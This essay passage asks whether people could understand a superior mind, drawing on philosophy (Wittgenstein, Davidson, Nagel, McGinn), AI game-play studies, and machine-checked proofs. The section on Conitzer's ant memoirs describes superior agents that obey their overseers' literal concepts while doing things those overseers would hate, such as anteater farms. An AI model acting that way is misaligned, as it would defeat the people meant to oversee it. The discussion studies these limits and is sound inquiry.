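OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public set of games, the same two changes raised that model's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Both versions could have about the same amount in view at once, so the gain came from keeping more useful material rather than from a larger memory.

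The two experiments may not have given a mind extra memory. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so the standard harness takes away something they normally rely on. A chess player who forgot every plan after each move would play badly, but this wouldn't show how much a good player would gain from a perfect memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores use one set-up for every model to keep the comparison fair. That is a good reason to use the standard harness for ranking models, but the result still doesn't measure what more memory can add.

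The harness does not explain everything, despite TNW's title. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7. With better memory management, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent, while Astra scored nearly 100 (on a different set of games, so the comparison is rough). ARC Prize noticed that Astra's notes were unusually precise and compact. For each game, Astra invented a shorthand that recorded a plan in a few characters, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". A model that writes better notes gets more out of the same memory, so it is hard to separate the effect of memory from that of the model's quality.

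Astra probably lacked different things in the games and on the Erdős conjectures, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict. In the games, it could work out the rules but forgot them between moves, so restoring its memory was almost enough. On the conjectures, it already had a persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that these additions made no difference to accuracy on an earlier set of open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Even with the library and a few more attempts, Astra still failed on 56 of the Erdős conjectures. It may have lacked an idea that it would never have found, or one that needed a thousand times more work. Epoch AI increased its total spending about elevenfold, which is very little compared with the million-fold speed-ups in Bostrom's examples.

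## Arguments that a superior mind would be unintelligible to humans

Experiments can measure how much a model improves with more time or memory, but they can't show whether people could understand a mind that had improved far more. Some philosophers have tried to answer that question in advance by asking what understanding requires, and their most famous example is an animal that nobody considers superior to humans.

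### The talking lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," in Part II of *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, calls this one of Wittgenstein's most quoted and least understood remarks. People usually quote it alone, but it comes from a short passage about finding other people puzzling.

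In that passage, Wittgenstein describes a traveller who comes to a country with entirely strange traditions. She has mastered the language but still does not understand the people. She cannot find her feet with them, and he adds that this is not because she can't hear what they say to themselves. Just before the remark about the lion, he calls the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him" a picture, which expresses a conviction without giving the reasons for it.

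Commentators often explain Wittgenstein's remark about the lion with a phrase he uses elsewhere, "form of life", meaning the shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, counts only three uses of the phrase in the *Investigations* and denies that it was a technical term. Wittgenstein used it to stress that speaking is part of how people live together. On this view, a child learning a language learns how to act and respond to others, rather than how to calculate the meanings of sentences.

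Measuring illustrates what Wittgenstein meant when he wrote that people who share a language agree in form of life and not in opinions. Two people can disagree about the length of a table only because they agree about what measuring is. Hacker points out that agreeing that a ruler is one metre long amounts to nothing unless they also agree on how to lay it against the table and read off the length. Their results also have to match most of the time. If everyone who measured the table got a different answer, the practice would die out, and "a metre long" would lose its use.

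Some states of mind may also depend on a form of life. Wittgenstein thought that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but suggested that only those who can talk can hope. Hacker defends this by looking at how people use the word "hope". Nobody can hope for what they know to be impossible or inevitable, so it would be puzzling if someone hoped that Wednesday would follow Tuesday. A dog wagging its tail at dinner time expects food, but it does not grasp those limits. If Hacker is right, a mind with richer practices than ours could have attitudes we lack, much as dogs lack hope.

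### What Wittgenstein meant

Wittgenstein's remark about the lion looks false as a claim about zoology. A blog post, *If a lion could talk about what matters to it* (2022), observes that lions already speak, since people who hear a roar generally know what it means. Zoologists have made similar complaints. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, replies that Wittgenstein chose the lion only as an example of a creature he found alien. Readers who find lions easy to understand can substitute a stranger animal.

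Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took this to mean that a lion's way of living is so far from ours that none of its noises could count as speech. On this reading, the talking lions of fairy tales are people in the shape of lions. Schroeder finds the point plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein was making it, since someone who thought time travel logically impossible would hardly say that if you could travel back in time, you would be unable to reach the eighteenth century. Hans-Johann Glock suggested that lions might have a language of complex growls and roars that we could never learn. But Wittgenstein's remark was that we could not understand *him*, the lion, rather than his language, and elsewhere he held that we could not call noises a language if we could not learn to understand them.

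Schroeder reads Wittgenstein as attacking the idea that understanding someone means seeing what is going on inside their mind. If that idea were right, we could understand a lion that put all its thoughts into words. But a male lion that takes over a pride may kill the previous male's cubs, and the killing would seem no less strange if the lion first announced it in plain English.

Wittgenstein's manuscripts support Schroeder's reading. In an early draft, Wittgenstein followed the remark about the lion with a sentence about how its behaviour makes it an enigma to us. In a later draft, he followed it with the remark that we might fail to understand a person who expressed everything within him. Steven Burns also read the lion remark in context, in a 1994 article that *Talking Lions* (Bifford and Moser, 2024) discusses at length, and took it as an exaggerated case of the ordinary experience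 of finding someone unfathomable.

Wittgenstein often experienced failures of understanding between people. In 1949 he wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa that people are misled by looking so much alike. If some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, he thought, nobody would expect them all to understand one another. *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (Sandis, 2015) quotes the letter, along with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's admission that she knew Wittgenstein well and was very sure she did not understand him.

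So the remark probably wasn't a prediction about talking animals, let alone machines, but it is still relevant to anyone who hopes to understand a superior mind by reading its thoughts. Even a complete transcript in clear English might make its behaviour no easier to understand.

### The hungry lion

Many readers reply that a talking lion would speak about things we know. The blog post lists hunger, threat, opportunity and reproduction, which matter to us and to lions for the same evolutionary reasons. The post then questions this reply, because it assumes that language is a pyramid with words for biological needs at the bottom, and human language may not be built that way.

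*If a Lion Could Talk, We Could Not Understand Him* (Baron, 2005) tests the reply on three imaginary lions. The basic lion has the mind of a real lion plus speech. If it told Wittgenstein that it was going to eat him, he would understand, because people can observe pouncing and eating without knowing anything about a lion's inner life. He could also be sure that it was serious, because joking would require it to hold two possibilities in mind at once, which it cannot do.

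The enhanced lion has human mental capacities. It might joke in ways that people find funny, but it might also build institutions unlike any of ours. Baron asks us to imagine that humans had never had religion, and that a lion then tried to explain the Church of Lions, whose priests formulate doctrine about an unseen god called Leo. He thinks we would not understand. We might not at first, but children also start out without any religion and learn what it is by watching and asking questions. An unfamiliar practice can still be learnable, and Baron concedes that he cannot describe one that humans could not learn.

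Baron's third lion, the radical lion, is as clever as the second but does not think in terms of itself, other selves and an external world. He says he has no idea how it could think without these concepts. He is certain that humans would never understand such a lion, but the only reason he gives to believe that one is possible is that he can't rule it out.

The hunger reply therefore refutes the claim that people would understand *nothing* a lion said. They would understand what it said about food but might not understand what it said about theology.

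### From lions to superior minds

Maden (2026), in *Wittgenstein*, extends the remark to signals from alien intelligences, which people might never be able to interpret if the senders lived and perceived the world differently enough. One could argue in the same way that humans would not understand a superior mind, because understanding a speaker requires a shared form of life and a superior mind would not share ours. If Schroeder is right, this argument is not Wittgenstein's, but it could still be sound.

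The first premise is false if it requires two speakers to share all of a form of life, because travellers and historians understand a good deal about people who live very differently from themselves. Wittgenstein himself wrote that shared human behaviour allows an explorer to interpret an unknown language. Sandis adds that trying to understand someone is partly an attempt to bring them into one's own life, so there has to be some starting point, but not always an existing common culture.

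In 1964, the philosopher Peter Winch gave an example of how someone can begin to understand an unfamiliar practice. Alasdair MacIntyre could not make sense of people who carried a piece of wood they believed held their soul, and who anointed themselves as if for burial when they lost it. Winch compared them to someone who loses an engagement ring and is mortified. The comparison connects the practice to a familiar one without persuading anyone that wood can hold a soul, and a patient interpreter can look for more connections.

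A small overlap may not help the interpreter much, though. Sandis describes a joke from the cartoon *Futurama*, in which two aliens watch an episode of *Friends* and laugh in all the right places. Then one asks why Ross, the largest friend, does not simply eat the other five. The aliens understand a great deal but miss something so basic that no human would think to explain it. People could make a similar mistake about a superior mind and not notice for a long time.

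The second premise depends on what the superior mind is like. Bostrom's sped-up emulation of a human brain would remember a human childhood and might share nearly everything with us except its pace. Today's AI systems learn language from text that people wrote, use "hope" and "metre" in much the way people do, and get the same results in most simple calculations. By Hacker's standard, this is substantial agreement in practice. But they do not eat, raise children or grow old, and much human talk is connected with these experiences.

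The part shared with humans could also shrink, because a system that learned mostly from other machines would be less bound to human ways of speaking. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for its plans in ARC-AGI-3 games is a mild example of such a departure, although people could still read it.

Even if both premises were true, the argument would not depend on superiority. Lions are much worse than people at mathematics and planning, but they puzzle us because they live differently. A dull alien could be just as baffling as a brilliant one. The emulation would be far superior to us in speed without being alien at all.

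Schroeder illustrates the other kind of obstacle with a child watching people at a stock exchange. She shares their language and many of their habits, but she will not understand what they are doing because their reasons are too complicated for her. Most children outgrow this. People who think a superior mind would be permanently unintelligible have to show that adults could face a similar obstacle and never outgrow it.

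### Davidson's objection and Nagel's reply

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a language humans could never interpret makes sense. His argument, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), depends on how an interpreter begins to understand an unknown language. Davidson called the method radical interpretation. As Baron explains it, the interpreter observes a speaker's sounds, actions and surroundings and tries to make sense of them together. If a lion makes a certain sound whenever there is an antelope nearby and at no other time, the sound probably means "antelope".

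An interpreter can understand a speaker only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about the world, which philosophers call the principle of charity. An interpreter who allowed that the speaker might be wrong about nearly everything could not connect any sound with any object. Davidson concluded that people can recognise a disagreement only if they agree about most other things.

Davidson asked what evidence could show that a creature's sounds were a language if no one could ever interpret them. Any evidence that we could never interpret them would also be a reason to think that they were not speech.

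Davidson did not think this was enough by itself, so he added an argument about truth. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the German, and we can write a similar statement for any sentence we can translate. We could not write one for any sentence in a language that we could not translate at all. Davidson inferred that we do not know what we mean when we say that such a language contains truths that ours can't express.

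Davidson also considered whether an intermediary could vouch for a language we cannot translate. In his example, we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. He replied that we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians, and in particular whether the word we took to mean "translate" really meant that. In a modern version, one AI system would assure people that another system's signals were a language too advanced for humans to understand.

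Davidson's suspicion seems excessive here. If two machines exchanged signals and then built a bridge from opposite banks that met in the middle, the bridge would be good evidence that they had communicated, even if nobody could interpret the signals. Archaeologists are confident that Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, records a language, though nobody can read it. Davidson could correctly answer that Linear A is only uninterpreted so far, but the case still shows that we can have evidence of a language without interpreting it.

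Charity can also lead an interpreter to accept a wrong translation, and this risk matters more when the speaker is superior. Baron imagines lions that care about quantities of food and use one word, meaning something like "a meal for six lions", for either a wildebeest or two antelopes. An interpreter who mostly saw them with wildebeest would translate the word as "wildebeest" and find that it nearly always fitted. She would discover the mistake only when the lions used the word for two antelopes. If a mind drew finer distinctions than ours, our translation of its language could likewise work for years and still be wrong.

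Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He noted that some people cannot form ideas that others can. For example, someone who never develops beyond the mental age of nine will not understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Nagel then imagined a whole species like this, whose language we could translate into part of ours. He argued that there would be truths they could not conceive of, even if adults like us had never existed.

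Nagel then imagined beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of these permanent nine-year-olds. They could correctly say that some truths are beyond human concepts, and those truths would still exist, and still be beyond us, if the beings did not exist. A philosopher among the nine-year-olds who argued, like Davidson, that talk of inconceivable truths made no sense would be mistaken, and Nagel saw no reason to think our own position was different.

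His example raises the possibility of a language that is only partly intelligible, which Davidson's central argument leaves aside. The nine-year-olds would recognise that adults speak a language, since they could talk to them about breakfast and the weather, but they would not understand certain parts of it. Davidson's objection is strongest against a language that nobody could interpret at all. It gives little reason to rule out one that was mostly clear but contained passages nobody could follow. Davidson did discuss partial failures of translation, and thought that in such cases no sharp line separates a difference in concepts from a difference in belief. That may be true of adults who disagree, but it is a poor description of a nine-year-old who cannot understand relativity, because the child has no rival opinion about curved spacetime.

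Nagel's analogy makes it coherent to suppose that some truths are beyond us, but it doesn't show that any particular truth is. As with Vinge's dog, the conclusion about humans also assumes that there is a level of intelligence above ours, and actual nine-year-olds don't help establish this because their limits are temporary.

### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn claimed to have found a specific truth that humans cannot grasp. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Closure depends on the mind, so a monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a human may be able to grasp properties that a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if a mind is closed to it.

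McGinn's example was consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains why brains are conscious, and asked how people could ever form a concept of it. Through introspection we are aware of our own consciousness, but we learn nothing about how it depends on the brain. By observing the brain we learn about things in space, such as cells and electrical signals, and nothing we observe seems to explain consciousness. Scientists also introduce concepts for things they can't observe, but McGinn thought they do this only to explain what they can observe, and that they would never need consciousness to explain the physical data. He concluded that humans can't grasp the property, though a different kind of mind might find it unremarkable.

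The weak point in McGinn's argument is its claim about how scientists form concepts. People used mathematics to arrive at ideas such as curved spacetime, which do not much resemble anything they see. McGinn would have to show that no future method of this kind could lead to the missing property, and he cannot show that by surveying present methods.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett argued against the comparison between human and animal limits. A monkey cannot understand a question about electrons, let alone the answer, so it is not even baffled. Humans understand questions about consciousness and free will well enough to argue over them. Dennett took this as a sign that these problems are not beyond us in the way that physics is beyond monkeys.

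Being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer, though it is fair to object to the analogy with monkeys that humans can ask questions monkeys cannot. A nine-year-old can ask why the sky is dark at night, but a full answer involves the age and expansion of the universe. And if humans were as unable to conceive of something as monkeys are to conceive of electrons, nobody would ask about it, so a lack of bafflement would not prove that humans could understand it.

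Dennett's other argument starts from a view that defenders of closure, such as Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, also hold, that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of grammatical sentences. Dennett argued that among all possible books of short English sentences, one must contain the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will. He asked why people who can understand every sentence in that book could not understand the book.

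In an example of Wittgenstein's, as Schroeder describes it, one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19 and another tries to find the rule. The next number is 29, and the formula is *n*² + *n* − 1. But someone may have the formula in mind and still not know how to use it. Understanding is an ability to go on, and a reader can take in every word of an explanation without gaining that ability.

A defender of Dennett can say that the best book would first teach the reader algebra and then whatever else was needed, but the book's length then becomes a problem. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. In practice, no individual could finish a longer explanation, even if each page was easy. A team could divide up the reading, but each member might then understand only a part. Deutsch, who holds that people can understand anything that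 can be explained, would treat this as a shortage of speed and memory that technology could fix.

No one has established a case of cognitive closure in humans, and it is hard to see what would establish one. A problem that people have failed to solve for centuries might be beyond human understanding or merely difficult, and the two would look the same to us.

### Aligning humans with ants

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, focuses more on whether people could tell a superintelligence what to do than on whether they could understand it. Conitzer assumes that AI researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, which is getting a system to act as people want, and that the machine will obey. He argues that people would still struggle to give it sensible instructions, because it would probably have options that no human had thought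 of and that human concepts describe poorly.

Nobody can give an example of an option that humans could not have imagined. Conitzer therefore writes a series of imaginary memoirs in which humans take the place of the superior mind and ants take the place of humans. The human narrators serve the ants and do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and throw spears at anteaters. When the ants begin dying of a disease, the humans keep doing these tasks, since nobody has asked them to study disease and the ants have no concept of it. In the second, the humans are free to act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colony. They build enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants to spear them. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they cannot conceive of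 an anteater farm.

The next three memoirs describe safer arrangements, but many ants die under each of them. In one, the humans may study the world in their spare time but must act only as they did before. In another, they may only pass on information. In the third, they may take only actions that ants would recognise, so they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal drug.

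The remaining two scenarios give the humans more freedom. In one, they may change anything except the sacred Ant Hill, and they fill the galaxy with laboratories and defences for the ants, which stay on Earth and do not know what a planet is. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, since an ant that could understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant.

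If the ants limit the humans to actions that ants can understand, they give up most of the help that humans could provide. If they don't, they cannot judge what the humans do on their behalf.

People already face a mild form of this dilemma. A patient who wants to walk again can tell a surgeon so without understanding the operation, because she will recognise the result. Ants could ask for the benefits of antifungal drugs in the same way, at least if they can want fewer ants to die, but they have no concept of what spaceships would achieve. Conitzer's argument is therefore more convincing about unfamiliar outcomes than about unfamiliar means, and it is unclear how many of the choices people would have to make involve unfamiliar outcomes.

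The comparison with ants is also very unfavourable to people, who could question a superintelligence and ask it for simpler versions of its answers, while ants cannot ask what an anteater farm is. Conitzer admits that the analogy is broken in several ways but says it suits his purposes. He also considers that a superintelligence might only slightly surpass humans, so that a talented person could just about follow it on any one topic after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions.

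He thinks this would require that nothing significant be permanently beyond human learning, and he doubts anyone can be confident of that. As evidence, he writes that people have made little progress towards a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics in the century since its initial development.

Whether quantum physics is at the limit of human comprehension depends on what one means by comprehension. Physicists calculate with quantum theory every day, and engineers use it to design lasers and computer chips. Physicists can predict the results of experiments and check those predictions very precisely, but they have no agreed account of why nature behaves as the theory predicts.

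### Predicting, following, checking and explaining

People use "understand" for several abilities that often occur separately. One is predicting what someone will do. Another is following someone, which Schroeder describes as being able to imagine doing the same oneself. The others are checking whether an answer is right, and explaining why it is right or why someone acted as they did.

Schroeder illustrates the gap between predicting and following with a Monty Python sketch. Whenever a customer says "mattress", a department store salesman called Mr Lambert puts a bag over his head, and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". After a few rounds, anyone can predict what he will do without being able to follow him. It might still be possible to explain his behaviour by its causes, as it is for an alcoholic who drinks against his own interests.

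People can also predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or 0.99 points a game. A spectator who has never played can therefore predict the winner with great confidence, but neither she nor the weaker player can predict the stronger player's moves. If the weaker player could always predict them, in any position, he could play the same moves himself and would be just as strong.

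People cannot predict in detail the decisions of a mind that is better at deciding than they are, unless it helps them. This limits how well they can understand any superior mind. But if they know what the mind is trying to achieve, its superiority makes some outcomes easier to predict.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, a person may have to try up to 24 prime numbers, but anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 89 × 97 is correct. For a 600-digit number, a computer can multiply the factors almost instantly, but no publicly known method on ordinary computers could find them in a reasonable time. A person could therefore rely on a superior mind's factors without trusting that mind or understanding how it found them.

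Some answers are hard to check. To confirm a machine's claim that White can force checkmate in ten moves, a person has to see that White has a good answer to everything Black might do. If Black had 35 legal replies at each of nine turns, there would be about 79 trillion lines to examine. Losing to the machine from that position would be evidence but not proof. The only way to confirm that an economic policy will make a country richer in 50 years is to wait, and even then nobody would know what the alternative would have done.

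A verified answer may also come without an explanation that people can use. The Lean version of an OpenAI model's Erdős proof is far too long for a person to read with understanding, though a computer can verify every step. In that case, people also had the short original proof. A superior mind might produce proofs that have no short version, so mathematicians would know that a theorem was true without knowing why. The reverse also happens, as when seismologists can explain an earthquake afterward but cannot predict the day of the next one.

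The arguments for unintelligibility concern different abilities on this list. The lion and the traveller's hosts are hard to follow, even for someone who has learned to predict them. Under McGinn's closure, people can never explain consciousness, but they can still predict when an anaesthetic will remove it. Conitzer's ants are worse off because they cannot check whether the humans have done them good. That inability would probably matter most to people who had to live with a superior mind.

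### Systems that people can learn from

Some AI researchers want humans to be able to learn from a superhuman system. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues argue that such a system must be open-ended. In *What is AI superintelligence?* (2024), Salim summarises open-endedness as a continuous supply of outputs that a human observer would both regard as novel and be able to learn from.

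The formal definition uses ℓ(*t*, *T*), an observer's expected error when predicting output number *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs. The system is novel if, for any fixed *t*, there are always later outputs with larger expected errors. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier outputs always reduces the expected error for a given *T*. Suppose an observer who has seen ten outputs expects an error of 4 for the 20th and 7 for the 40th. The later output is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the expected error for the 20th drops to 3 once the observer has seen fifteen outputs, the observer is learning.

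A clock is not open-ended, because it soon stops surprising anyone. A screen of random dots is not open-ended either, because watching it for longer does not help anyone predict the next pattern.

By this definition, the same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering could find them novel and learn from them, while an alien with far more knowledge might find nothing new. If a machine's designs went beyond what people could learn, people would be in the mouse's position. The machine would no longer be open-ended for them, though its designs might be better than ever.

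The definition therefore only sets out which superior systems Hughes and colleagues would count as open-ended for people. It does not show that people will be able to understand a superior mind. They cite AlphaGo, the Go program from which human players have learned, as a narrow example. Learnability matters a great deal for building on a machine's discoveries or noticing its mistakes, but less for some other uses. For example, a machine that designed cures no doctor could learn from would not meet the definition, but patients could still tell whether they had recovered.

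## Observations of people studying systems that outperform them

People have spent years studying programs that beat them at Go and chess, and mathematicians have recently begun to study proofs that an AI system found first. So far, people have been better at learning from a machine's choices and checking its answers than at explaining either.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players try to surround territory with stones. Move 37 of the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

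That number measures how unusual the move was for people, not how hard it is to understand. Players still discuss move 37, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an exceptionally strong, novel idea.

Later programs were stronger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to an intermediate version of AlphaGo in 2017. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as Gobet and Sala (2019) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A few months after his loss, AlphaGo Zero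 won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether professional Go players had learned from such programs by scoring more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. For each position, KataGo, another superhuman program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after KataGo's own choice. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If the player's move gave a 49 per cent chance of winning and KataGo's gave 52 per cent, the player scored 97. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, since players seem to have learned most from AI about the early stages.

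The quality of play in Go had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Players made these novel moves earlier in the game after the programs appeared. Before then, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, which reduced the difference to 0.09.

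Players evidently learned something they could apply in positions they had never seen, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed the 40 per cent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. It also appeared between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of openings are historically new by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line.

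Go players in the Korean Army had no access to the new software during their service. *Computers and chess masters* reports that they did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This helps check whether the programs caused the change in play after 2016, which a before-and-after comparison alone cannot prove. The article also describes a separate study in which younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

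This is good evidence that people can absorb part of a superior player's judgement, but not that they can explain it, because a player may recognise a promising shape on the board without knowing why it works. The study also uses KataGo's evaluations as the standard, so it would penalise a good move that KataGo underrated. Strong Go programs have weaknesses that people can exploit, so their evaluations are not always right.

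### Concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts inside its neural network, even though it could have developed entirely different ones. The researchers used a method called probing. They took positions in which they knew the value of some human concept and tested whether a simple formula could recover that value from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each position. For many concepts, the formula was accurate.

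Probing can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that people lacked, so they couldn't work from a list of known ones. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should average about 0.61 points a game against the weaker. The positions where they differed were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

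AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. In each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that would tell the two apart. At every step, the weighted sum *v* · *z*⁺ should be higher than *v* · *z*⁻, where *z*⁺ is the list of activations at that step of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is the list at the same step of an inferior one. Among the lists of weights that qualify, the method picks the one whose weights add up to the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This makes most of the weights zero and keeps the concept simple.

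Suppose the network has just three activations, which are 2, 5 and 1 after the preferred move and 2, 3 and 4 after the inferior one. Multiplying them by weights of 0, 1 and 0 and adding the results gives 5 for the preferred move and 3 for the inferior one, so the second activation is enough to separate the moves. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations, and the weights had to work for whole sequences of moves. They could then use a set of weights to find other positions in which it also separated the good continuation from the bad. These positions became puzzles that illustrated the concept.

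Most candidates were not worth teaching. Some repeated what people already knew, and others applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested each candidate on a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's puzzles. They trained the student on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because a useful concept should help the student more than general practice does. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

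The researchers used a second filter to test for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters would leave about 175 of 10,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the solutions were sequences of moves without explanation.

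| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. All four players improved, but that is a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 0.12, which looks too small. Players improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, and whole-number changes in that pattern cannot give a standard error below about 0.32. Even at 0.32, the true average gain could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles out of four.

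After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who look for unobvious ideas all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions would have helped to test this, but the study included this kind of comparison only for the AI student.

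One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into attacking it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the usual count, and come out with the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

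A chess player can easily follow this explanation, but it covers only one position, and the concept is supposed to be what all the positions in its set have in common. In another puzzle from the same set, White prepares an odd-looking pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve the placement of White's pieces and exploit the opponent's weaknesses, though they warn that their descriptions may not capture the whole idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and so had learned to use it, at least to some extent, before anyone could say exactly what it was.

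### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can often know that a result is correct before they have learned anything from it. The largest example is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

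About 300 of the results came with computer-checked proofs in Lean, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step not yet proved in Lean, so a complete proof must not contain any. Quartz (2026) reported that ten earlier proofs that OpenAI released in August contained none. If a complete proof passes the check, its conclusion follows from Lean's basic assumptions, whether or not anyone trusts the model.

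The guarantee covers only the statement someone wrote in Lean, which might differ from the one mathematicians had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knew how to do this for centuries. If the Lean version says "differ by at most 2" and doesn't require the primes to be different, 11 can be paired with itself, and the theorem follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would rightly accept the proof, so a person still has to compare the definitions with the original problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that mathematicians must also assess the assumptions and significance of a formally verified result.

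Even a correct proof of the right statement may not explain why it is true. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A computer can check this by adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² and confirming that the total is (*n* + 1)². You can also lay out the numbers as dots, so that each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. Both arguments establish the result, but many people feel that they understand it only when they see the squares. For a proof of several hundred pages, finding a similarly clear explanation may be most of the work.

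Many of OpenAI's results lacked even the first kind of assurance. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, the sort of error a check in Lean would catch, and revised 14 others.

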